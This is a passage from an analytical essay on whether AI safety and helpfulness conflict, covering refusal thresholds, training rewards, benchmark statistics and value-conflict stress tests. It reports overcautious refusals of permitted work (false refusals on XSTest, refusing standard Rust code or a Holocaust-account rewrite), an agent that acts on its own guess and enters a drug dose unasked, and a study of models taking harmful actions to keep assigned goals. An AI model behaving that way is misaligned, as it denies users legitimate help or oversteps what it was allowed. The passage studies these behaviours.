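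Their method, *boundary guidance*, rewards responses for being far from the threshold in either direction. With *u* as a usefulness score and *t* as the classifier's probability, the reward is

*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

A blatantly harmful response gets the same bonus as a clearly safe one, because the filter can easily catch it.

Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, 38% were ordinary instructions, and 11% were harmful questions. They compared each trained model with its original version on the same test prompts, applying the filter to both. The table gives the average change per prompt, with helpfulness scored from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3.

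| Model | Benign: helpfulness | Benign: harm | Jailbreak: helpfulness | Jailbreak: harm | Harmful: helpfulness | Harmful: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | −0.18 | −0.02 | +0.37 | −0.10 | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 9B | +0.11 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.03 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.27 |

In the three larger models, helpfulness on benign prompts rose slightly, and there was almost no harm to remove. On jailbreaks, harm fell and helpfulness didn't change significantly. The larger models became both less harmful and less helpful only on harmful prompts.

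The overall average doesn't show this. Qwen 7B's helpfulness rose by 0.03 over the whole test set, but it would have fallen by 0.06 if half of the prompts had been harmful. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method's success depends on the prompts a company receives.

Part of the trade-off on harmful prompts comes from the scoring. A blocked response automatically gets the lowest helpfulness and harm scores, so both scores fall if training leads the filter to block a harmful answer it used to let through. The same happens when a model switches from complying to refusing. Training responses were also limited to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, which leaves little room to explain a refusal and offer alternatives. The results therefore don't show that a safer response to these prompts had to be less helpful.

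The size of the trade-off also depended on the reward. When Ball and Haupt left out the usefulness score and rewarded only distance from the threshold, Qwen 14B's helpfulness on harmful prompts fell by 0.15 instead of 0.33, while harm still fell by 0.20. The same reward made the smallest model refuse nearly everything. The model's helpfulness on benign prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24, while harm fell by only 0.02.

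These numbers come from single training runs, and some depend on which model judged the responses. GPT-4.1 rated the larger models trained without the usefulness score slightly more helpful overall than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated Qwen 14B more helpful, but it rated Qwen 7B and Gemma less helpful, by 0.24 and 0.20. Both judges rated all the models less harmful than before.

### Is redirection really help?

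One objection to safe-completions is that they change what counts as helpful instead of resolving the conflict between safety and helpfulness. In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines and suggests saving up for the earbuds, which may be good advice but doesn't help the user do what they asked about.

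How helpfulness is scored can change the correlation a good deal, even if the responses stay the same. The three responses to the sister prompt had a correlation of −0.94 when the refusal that points to help got 2 points for helpfulness. If only direct help counts, that refusal gets 1 point, like the flat refusal, and the correlation is −1. If it gets full marks, the correlation is −0.5.

Researchers score redirections differently. The rubric in *HiRoute* (2026) applies only to safe responses and gives high helpfulness scores to concrete, relevant alternatives. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts an effective redirection as a refusal. If a model learned to redirect users instead of refusing flatly, its helpfulness score would rise under the *HiRoute* rubric, but its refusal rate would stay the same under the other paper's definition.

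The objection is correct about malicious requests. If someone wants to do harm, the response that best serves that aim is harmful, even if the grading gives points for offering alternatives. But redirection may still be useful. OpenAI's human reviewers preferred the safe-completion models even though they had no rubric that gave credit for redirection. And most people who send an ambiguous request may have a legitimate purpose that a safe answer can serve directly.

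In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants imagine a benign or malicious motive for ambiguous requests and rate the responses. Participants preferred full compliance whichever motive they imagined. Partial compliance, which gave general information without actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. If a full answer is unsafe, safety and helpfulness therefore still conflict, but a partial answer sacrifices less helpfulness, as users judge it, than a refusal does.

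Partial compliance may reduce helpfulness more than the participants' reactions suggest, though. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague answer that appears cooperative and never openly refuses. Some participants may have been less annoyed because they didn't notice that the model was withholding anything. Uppaal and colleagues' results for high-level answers also show that we can't assume such answers are safe.

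Current models rarely give partial answers by default. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models mostly used flat or explained refusals when they declined, and that six reward models undervalued partial compliance. Training with such reward models would tend to leave a model with only refusals and full answers, in which case the correlation is −1.

Even a good safe-completion can be less useful to an honest user than a direct answer. In Yuan and colleagues' fireworks example, someone preparing a legal display would probably have found o3's numbers more useful than GPT-5's advice to consult the data sheet. Publishing separate scores for direct and indirect help, which OpenAI combines into a single helpfulness score, would show how often this happens.

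## Trade-offs across models: refusal thresholds, agents and rankings

A model may have to trade safety against helpfulness even if no single request forces the choice. Suppose a full answer is the best response to every benign request and a refusal is the best response to every harmful one, because help with a crime has no worthwhile benefit. The model still has to work out which requests are harmful. If it can't be sure, it needs a rule for how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses, and any rule will turn away some honest users and help some criminals.

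### One threshold for many requests

Suppose the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for benign requests and higher for harmful ones.

| Distance between the means | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
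| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 makes the model refuse another nine in 100 harmful requests and another 15 in 100 benign ones. Comparing responses to the same request would never reveal this trade-off, because the model treats a given request the same way every time. In the third row, the model separates the two kinds of request better, and it refuses more harmful requests and fewer benign ones than in the first row.

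The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *d* be the distance between the means. Let *K* be the number of benign requests per harmful one, multiplied by the cost of refusing a benign request and divided by the cost of answering a harmful one. The threshold with the lowest total cost is then

*d*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*

If 1% of requests are harmful and answering one is 99 times as bad as refusing a benign one, *K* is 1 and the best threshold for *d* = 2 is 1. Out of 10,000 requests, the model refuses 84 harmful ones and 1,571 benign ones, so 95% of the requests it refuses are benign. If answering a harmful request is only ten times as bad, the best threshold is 2.15, and the model refuses 44% of harmful requests and 1.6% of benign ones. Choosing a threshold therefore requires someone to decide how bad each mistake is. Röttger and colleagues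 think it reasonable to tolerate some false refusals, since these make a model less useful but don't obviously cause harm.

Models differ both in their refusal thresholds and in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A comparison across models mixes these differences, so the correlation between safety and helpfulness could be positive, negative or close to zero. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a correlation close to zero.

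### Caution and discrimination on XSTest

We can estimate both quantities from a model's two refusal rates, if the normal curves are roughly right. Let *z*(*p*) be the point below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. Then

- *d* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of benign requests refused)
- threshold = −*z*(share of benign requests refused)

The table applies these formulas to the outright refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. They tested Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral-7B with and without standing instructions to behave safely.

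| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | *d* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with instructions | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2, without | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B, with instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B, without | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The safety instructions lowered Llama 2's refusal threshold but left its ability to discriminate between safe and unsafe prompts about the same. They caused many more false refusals and had very little benefit, since the model never fully complied with an unsafe prompt even without them. GPT-4 had a higher threshold and discriminated better than Llama 2 with or without the instructions.

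Mistral's instructions seem to have improved its discrimination between safe and unsafe prompts as well as lowering its threshold. But the improvement could be an artifact of the formula, which assumes that suspicion scores vary equally in both groups. If they vary only about 0.6 times as much among unsafe prompts, a lower threshold alone would explain both of Mistral's rates.

Real models also don't have one suspicion score that works the same way on every topic. With its instructions, Llama 2 refused 24 of 25 safe questions on topics such as killing someone in a video game, but only three of 25 about public information such as the address of a government office. Mistral with instructions refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but readily justified it against disabled people. A developer could therefore correct specific mistakes without changing how cautious the model is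 in general.

Newer models make few mistakes on XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six leading 2025 models on safety tests run at Stanford. All six scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest. On HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, their scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. The correlation between the two tests is 0.08, so the models that resisted harmful requests best did about as well on XSTest as the others.

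Two models with different refusal thresholds can get the same overall XSTest score. If every prompt counts equally, a model scores 0.95 if it refuses 9% of the safe prompts and makes no other mistakes, or if it answers every safe prompt and complies with 11% of the unsafe ones.

The two rates would be easy to separate, because Stanford's AIMS lab has released responses from 81 language models to all 450 prompts by Röttger and colleagues. The lab fitted a Rasch model, which gives each language model one ability and each prompt one difficulty, to these 36,450 responses. When one correct and one incorrect response held out from fitting were compared, the Rasch model gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct 90% of the time. If language models differed mainly in caution, a single ability should predict their responses poorly, because cautious models would do better on unsafe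 prompts and worse on safe ones. But prompts also differ in difficulty, and that alone could account for much of the 90%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* release would allow a similar analysis for 26 models, using 150 benign but sensitive prompts and 150 toxic ones. It detects refusals by searching for typical phrases, so it would miss refusals that are worded unusually.

### Do newer models improve on both?

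Anthropic (2026) tested two of its small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and its successor Haiku 5.5, on 61 coding requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests that it permits, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Each model got every request ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, up from 66.6%, and failed to help with only 1.1% of the permitted ones, down from 11.3%. By the formulas above, *d* doubled from 1.6 to 3.3, and the threshold rose from 1.2 to 2.3. Haiku 5.5 needed more evidence before it refused but was still safer, because it was much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

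The change from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 looks more like a trade-off. On a similar set of coding requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably but also refused benign ones more often. Claude Opus 5, which came out a month later, kept a high rate of harmless responses in more general tests, and Anthropic ranks its false-refusal rate among the lowest of the company's recent models.

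When results are averaged over topics, a change on one topic can look like a change in the model's refusal threshold. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Opus 4.6. False refusals fell from 0.71% to 0.06%, and harmless responses to harmful requests fell from 99.27% to 97.84%. Nearly all of the decline in harmless responses came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A higher refusal threshold would also lower both rates, but it should have made the model less safe on most topics. The decline looks like a gap in one area of training, which Anthropic could probably close without making the model more cautious about everything else.

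False refusals haven't fallen steadily either. The review *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are all tiny and depend heavily on which benign requests a company puts in its test, since hardly any model will refuse a request that looks nothing like a harmful one.

Claude Fable 5's refusal rate depended heavily on which requests it was given. Anthropic reported very low rates of false refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests in which the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. It also refused about 35% of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam, where the system switched to an older model partway through. The two sets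 of results are compatible, since the outside tests included many questions in fields where Anthropic had added extra safeguards.

A company can lose less helpfulness to such safeguards by using more information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only through programs for trusted customers. If fewer of those customers mean harm, *K* is larger for them, and the best threshold is higher. Anthropic also distinguishes between two kinds of vulnerability search. Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps people defend their own software, but its safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

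### Agents that act too soon

An agent can do harm while trying to carry out a legitimate request. Plaut studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, a second simulates its software tools, and a third scores the results for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. The original helpfulness rubric also gave credit for safety, so Plaut removed every reference to safety from it.

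In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After Plaut trained the model for safety, it asked the user for the dose instead and scored 3 and 2. An agent that first used its tools to find out the right dose could have scored 3 on both. Plaut lists typical scores for each kind of behaviour:

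| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completing the task in an unsafe way | 0–1 | 3 |
| Noticing what is missing and offering clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Completing the task with only minor risks | 2 | 3 |
| Gathering information, then acting safely | 3 | 3 |

Many of these tasks therefore involve no value conflict. Yet Plaut's trained models fell near a single downward-sloping line, and no configuration clearly improved both scores.

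A single habit could produce such a line. Suppose that an agent acts at once on a share *p* of its tasks, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and asks the user on the rest, scoring 3 and 2. Its average safety is 3 − 2*p* and its average helpfulness is 2 + *p*. If training changes only *p*, every configuration falls exactly on one line, and each point of safety costs half a point of helpfulness. This would happen even if every task had a response that scored 3 on both. The habit is a plausible one, since all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested typically acted at the first opportunity. (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download.)

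Plaut's published scores also include 28 versions of models as their developers released them, and these show the opposite relation:

| What each data point is | Correlation between safety and helpfulness |
|---|---|
| A released model, averaged over the tasks | +0.4 or +0.5, depending on which model did the scoring |
| A training configuration's change from its starting model | −0.88 |
| One attempt at one task, with all tasks pooled | about 0.1 in size |

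More capable models tend to be both more helpful and safer. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety over the two scorers, compared with 2.2 and 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The downward line therefore describes how this kind of training affected four fairly small models. We can't infer from it how helpful and safe an agent can be at the same time, and it is even weaker evidence about any single task.

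Plaut leaves open why the models didn't learn the better strategies in their training data, but mentions a lack of data as one possibility. The combined training sets had about 2,100 and 3,600 pairs of attempts, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 in the sets for a single goal.

The rule for selecting pairs may also have contributed. For training on both goals, Plaut averaged the two scores and kept only pairs in which the better attempt led by at least 2 points. Since the highest average is 3, the worse attempt could average at most 1. An attempt that completed the task unsafely, with 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, averages 1.5, as does an outright refusal. Neither could be the rejected attempt, so no training pair ranked a safe, complete attempt above either one. A reckless attempt that scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness could even be the preferred one if the other attempt averaged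 0.

The same rule could explain Plaut's main finding that safety training survives later training for helpfulness. He trained models for safety and then for helpfulness, and compared them with models trained for only one or the other. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained. When he trained for helpfulness first, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained. After safety training, a model that asks the user for missing details typically scores 2 for helpfulness. The rejected attempt in a helpfulness pair could score at most 1, so helpfulness training never penalised asking. Safety training did penalise reckless attempts, because they score 0 or 1 for safety. Plaut could test this explanation by repeating the training with a minimum lead of 1 point.

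His experiments used one benchmark and one training method, so models trained with other methods may well find strategies these models missed. His data could also show more about single tasks. To build the training sets, he ran 27 model versions on all 144 tasks, so each task has 27 scored attempts. Correlating safety with helpfulness across the attempts at each task would remove the effect of differences between tasks, but would still mix differences between models with chance variation in a single model's attempts.

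### How a ranking can create a trade-off

Reward models can also appear to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 of them, including chatbots asked to act as judges. In the harder of its two tests, called best-of-N, a reward model has to score the best response to a prompt above every weaker response on a list. The researchers ranked the ten best reward models separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings, and concluded that the two objectives trade off.

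But choosing the ten best models can create a negative correlation by itself. A model that is mediocre at judging harmlessness makes the top ten only if it is very good at judging helpfulness, and vice versa. Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for normal scores. Let *X* and *Y* be independent, each with a variance of 1. Their sum *X* + *Y* and their difference *X* − *Y* are then also independent, and each has a variance of 2. Selecting on the sum reduces the variance of the sum to a fraction *v* of what it was and leaves the variance of the difference alone. Since the covariance of *X* and *Y* is a quarter of the gap between the two variances, the correlation among the selected cases is

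*r* = (*v* − 1)/(*v* + 1)

Keeping the top 10% gives *v* = 0.169 and *r* = −0.71, although the two scores are unrelated in the full population. If the scores start with a correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

*r* = [*v*(1 + *ρ*) − (1 − *ρ*)] / [*v*(1 + *ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*)]

The table gives the results for unrelated scores and for scores with a correlation of +0.5:

| Share kept | Unrelated scores | Correlation of +0.5 before selection |
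|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Top 25% | −0.61 | −0.16 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 | −0.55 |

In RMB, the sign of the rank correlation depends on which reward models are included. The published best-of-N scores reproduce the −0.57 for the ten best models, but the correlation across all 19 is +0.55. Going from 19 models to ten reduces the variance of the combined score by 96% but the variance of the difference between the two scores by only 16%. The ten are therefore nearly equal in overall quality and differ mostly in which goal they judge better.

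If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of +0.55, the correlation would still be slightly positive among the top half of models. The correlation in RMB drops further because a few very weak models account for much of the spread in overall quality, and without them the remaining models differ little.

Several other features of the comparison weaken the case for a conflict. With ten models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this large in either direction about 9% of the time. Rankings also exaggerate small gaps. GPT-4o ranked first for harmlessness and seventh for helpfulness, but its accuracy on helpfulness was less than 7 percentage points below the best. Some of the chatbots also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules, which lowered their harmlessness scores. Those neutral verdicts were failures to do the judging task,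 and Zhou and colleagues argue that a good model should be able to distinguish judging a harmful request from receiving one.

The two rankings also come from different prompts, with 2,134 ordinary requests for helpfulness and 1,021 red-teaming prompts for harmlessness. So even a strong negative correlation across all 19 reward models would show only that models that do well on one set of prompts tend to do badly on the other.

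This kind of selection could also affect comparisons of assistants. It happens when a company trains 20 candidates and releases the two with the best combined scores for safety and helpfulness, or when a researcher studies only models near the top of a leaderboard. Among models selected this way, we should expect a negative correlation between the two scores even if they were unrelated among all the candidates. Companies could check for this by publishing both scores for the candidates they didn't release.

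## Prompts written to make values conflict

The test sets described so far mostly contain harmful, ordinary or ambiguous requests, and it is unclear how many of these involve a value conflict. Some researchers instead write prompts meant to make two values conflict, and see how models respond. They are selecting prompts for conflict, just as researchers can select models for high scores.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used a very large set of prompts written to make values conflict. They wanted to test *model specifications*, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. A specification may require a model both to assume that users mean well and to avoid helping anyone do harm, without explaining what to do when these rules conflict.

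### From pairs of values to prompts

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from Anthropic, identified 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in real conversations, from "transparency" to "filial piety". Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from this list. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's question that would require a trade-off between the two values.

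Many of these questions were too easy. Few users would mind, for example, if a model declined to name its favourite piece of music. So the team had models write two more versions of each question, in which the user strongly favoured one value or the other. In one of these prompts, the user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After discarding failed attempts, the team had over 410,000 prompts, about 300,000 of them distinct enough that models might respond to them differently.

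Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the prompts. For each value in a prompt, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it). A model matched each response to a point on each scale, so every response has a score for each of the two values.

One prompt is about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural communities should charge the poorer communities less. The conflict is between social equity and business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 strongly advocated lower prices for the poorer communities, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

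Suppose the first response scores 6 for equity and 2 for business, and the second scores 2 and 6. Neither is better on both. A third response, proposing a cheap basic plan that richer customers subsidise, might score 5 and 5, which would reduce the conflict without removing it. If a plan scored 6 on both, there would be no conflict.

### What the disagreement score leaves out

To measure disagreement on a prompt, Zhang and colleagues took the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and kept the larger result. They counted disagreement as high if it was at least 1.5, which means at least two models were 3 or more points apart. In over 220,000 of the 300,000 prompts, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and in over 70,000 the differences extended across most models.

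However, this measure does not show whether the two scores move in opposite directions. If six models score (6, 2) on the pricing question and the other six score (2, 6), the disagreement is 2. It is also 2 if six models score (6, 6) and six score (2, 2), but then half the models have given a better answer by both standards. The correlation between the two scores across models is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

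Tim's *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* quotes a prompt that may be closer to the second case. A volunteer helping the police with a case against a suspected child predator asks how investigators recover deleted files from a hard drive. The two values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and recommended digital forensics experts, and its response scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. A detailed answer would probably have scored higher on both. Any conflict in this prompt is between those two values and caution about misuse, which was not scored.

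Some disagreements came from plain mistakes. Several larger models refused to write code using a standard feature of the programming language Rust, apparently because the feature is called "unsafe", while smaller models wrote it. The published data include both scores for each response, so anyone could count the prompts on which one model's response was the best of the twelve on both values. That count would be a better guide to value conflict than the amount of disagreement.

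### Testing the written rules

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. Three models from different companies judged each response by majority vote. In the table, a response fails if the judges found that it broke the rules or that the rules were unclear about it. The last column is the third divided by the second.

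| Prompts (1,000 in each row) | At least one model fails | All five fail | Share of prompts with a failure where all five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

When all five models fail on a prompt, the researchers treat it as a sign of a problem in the rules, because five varied responses should include an acceptable one if the rules allow any. Such failures were 4.6 times as common on prompts where the OpenAI models disagreed as on random prompts. In another comparison, these failures were 13 times as common at the highest levels of disagreement as at the lowest (9.7% compared with 0.7%).

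But the last column barely changes, and 1.1% of 1,000 is only 11 prompts, so the small rise could be chance. Failures of every kind are more common on high-disagreement prompts, which may be the main reason that failures by all five models are more common there too. Disagreement is clearly useful for finding prompts on which some model breaks a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the rule was impossible to follow.

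The individual examples are better evidence that the rules have problems. When a user asks for something risky that also has legitimate research uses, complying may break the safety rules, and refusing may break the rule about assuming good intentions. In principle, the kind of partial answer OpenAI now trains for could satisfy both.

In another example, a user in a dangerous area wanted to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found all the responses compliant, so the rules did not favour the refusals that included suggestions, although these were more useful and no less safe.

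The judges also interpreted the rules differently. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. In one response, a model declined to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in Gen Z slang for her great-grandchild. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this acceptable pushback in the user's interest, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that users may have their own material rewritten as they like.

Models can also agree when the rules conflict. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals follow the rules on factual accuracy but break a rule about presenting any point of view. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) says more generally that a defect in a specification goes unnoticed if all models resolve it the same way. It adds, as Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge, that disagreement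 between models may come from differences in training or ability rather than from the specification.

### Free text and multiple choice

ConflictScope (Liu et al., September 2025) generates scenarios in which values chosen by researchers conflict, then ranks those values based on models' free-text responses. The ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model that compares values rather than responses. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) note in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* that models' priorities shift when they answer multiple-choice questions instead.

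Their own work suggests one reason for such shifts. They gave Qwen2.5-32B prompts in which it could keep a goal only by doing something harmful. In free text, the model could take the harmful action, refuse and lose the goal, or do neither, for instance by finding a safe alternative. The rate of harmful actions is therefore a product:

share of harmful responses = share that choose either option × share of those that choose harm

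Suppose 10 responses in 100 are harmful, 10 are refusals and 80 are neither. A multiple-choice question that offered only a harmful response and a refusal would leave out the other 80 and might suggest that the model is evenly split. It would also make the conflict look unavoidable, since the options don't include a better response.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On a sample of these, four models' free-text verdicts differed from their multiple-choice verdicts more than half the time. Some of this difference is noise from sorting free text into categories, since two people doing the same sorting agreed on only 66% of responses. But the models also blamed only the narrator less often in free text (9% of verdicts) than in multiple choice (38%),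 and 21% of free-text responses to the original dilemmas gave no verdict.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) also found only a weak correlation between the values that small models favoured in short answers and in long ones. They inferred the values in short answers from the model's decision and those in long answers from the order of its arguments, so the difference in method may explain part of the mismatch. The format can matter much less when the options stay the same. In one of Jaipersaud and Creager's tests, Qwen's choice between two answer labels almost perfectly predicted which action it then took with a software tool.

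Even rankings based on free text describe some models much better than others. Tim ranked the values in the stress test for each model, then used the rankings to predict which value would win on prompts that weren't used to fit them. The predictions were right 88% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. A single order of priorities therefore leaves much of o4-mini's behaviour unexplained.

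### How common are these conflicts?

The 70,000 prompts with wide disagreement make up nearly a quarter of the stress test, but we can't conclude that a quarter of ordinary requests would cause such disagreement, because the team asked for trade-offs and then made many of them more extreme. The prompts are still useful for studying the conflicts themselves, though they aren't a representative sample of those either. Models often refused to write prompts about serious biological and chemical risks, so the most dangerous requests are underrepresented.

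Data from real conversations give a rough idea of how common conflicts between values are. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those (25%) involved a tension between values, though with so few requests the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 35%. Those 23 are 0.23% of all the requests, which is a minimum because other kinds of request can also involve a tension. The values were broad human ones, such as security and independence, rather than helpfulness and harmlessness.

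Huang, Durmus and colleagues measured resistance to users' values, which is closer to a conflict over safety. In a week of conversations from February 2025, Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations that called for subjective judgement, or about 1.3% of all conversations. Most of these involved requests likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. Resistance is an imperfect sign of value conflict, since a model may refuse when a better response was available, or resolve a real dilemma in the user's favour. Still, both studies suggest that few ordinary requests create such conflicts.

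### When a model always makes the same choice

The stress test took one response from each model per prompt, so its results don't show which differences between models are stable and which are due to chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each dilemma three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four models, did so on 86.6%. If two of the three verdicts matched in nearly all the other cases, two runs of GPT-4.1 disagreed about 3% of the time and two runs of DeepSeek V3 about 9%. Two different models disagreed 29% of the time on average. These runs used a fairly low temperature, which makes a model more consistent, but most of the disagreement between models was clearly not due to chance.

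When a model is this consistent, its rollouts alone may not reveal a conflict. If no response to the pricing question scores 6 on both values, for example, a model might give either a response that favours equity, scoring 6 on equity and 2 on business, or one that favours business, scoring 2 on equity and 6 on business. If it favours business with probability *p*, the covariance between the two scores is −16*p*(1 − *p*).

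| Responses that favour business | Within-prompt covariance | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −1 |
| 4% | −0.61 | −1 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined |

Every row contains the same conflict, but the statistics don't show it when the model always makes the same choice. If Claude always withholds the whittling instructions from the would-be murderer, neither its helpfulness score nor its harmlessness score varies on that prompt, so their covariance is zero. An average within-prompt covariance near zero could therefore mean that few prompts involve a conflict, or that the model has a firm rule for resolving such conflicts.

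Comparing several models on the same prompt can reveal the conflict even when no single model varies. If half of them always favour equity and half always favour business, the correlation across models is −1. Rewording the prompt can also reveal the conflict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold dilemmas from a different point of view, 24% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. A model might always favour equity when a rural customer asks about prices and business when a manager does. The conflict would then appear only in the correlation between prompts, not among the rollouts for either wording.

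## Estimating the within-prompt relation, and what it cannot show

When a model's responses to a prompt vary, researchers can estimate how helpfulness and harmlessness are related among them. This takes many more responses per prompt than most studies collect, and scores accurate enough to tell similar responses apart. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the responses the model gave, so it could not show whether a better response was possible.

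### A model with two outcomes

Biologists have a similar problem when two behaviours seem correlated in a group of fish. Some fish may show more of both behaviours than others do, or each fish may show more of one when it shows more of the other. *Disparate behavioral types in wild and reared juveniles of gilthead seabream* separates these possibilities with a statistical model that treats both behaviours as outcomes and splits their correlation into between-fish and within-fish parts.

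The same model works for prompts. Let *x*ₚᵢ be the helpfulness score of rollout *i* of prompt *p*, and *y*ₚᵢ its harmlessness score. Then

*x*ₚᵢ = *μ*ₓ + *a*ₚ + *e*ₚᵢ

*y*ₚᵢ = *μ*ᵧ + *b*ₚ + *f*ₚᵢ

Here *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ are the grand means. The prompt effects *a*ₚ and *b*ₚ are the differences between the prompt's expected scores and those means, and *e*ₚᵢ and *f*ₚᵢ are the rollout's deviations from the prompt's expected scores. One covariance matrix describes how *a* and *b* vary between prompts, and another describes how *e* and *f* vary among rollouts of the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation is the covariance of *e* and *f* divided by the product of their standard deviations.

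Splitting the covariance with simple averages, as in the earlier worked example, is exact for the responses in hand. But the average of a few rollouts is partly luck, and the luck carries over into the between-prompt part. With *n* rollouts per prompt, the expected covariance of the prompt averages is

Cov(*a*, *b*) + Cov(*e*, *f*)/*n*

Suppose the prompts' expected safety and helpfulness scores are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, while the rollout deviations in the two scores each have a variance of 4 and a covariance of −2. With four rollouts per prompt, the average scores each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of −0.5, so they have a correlation of −0.25 across prompts even though the expected scores are uncorrelated. The two-outcome model accounts for this effect of the rollout deviations.

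A simpler approach predicts one score from the other. The economist Yair Mundlak proposed in 1978 that such regressions include each group's mean as a separate predictor:

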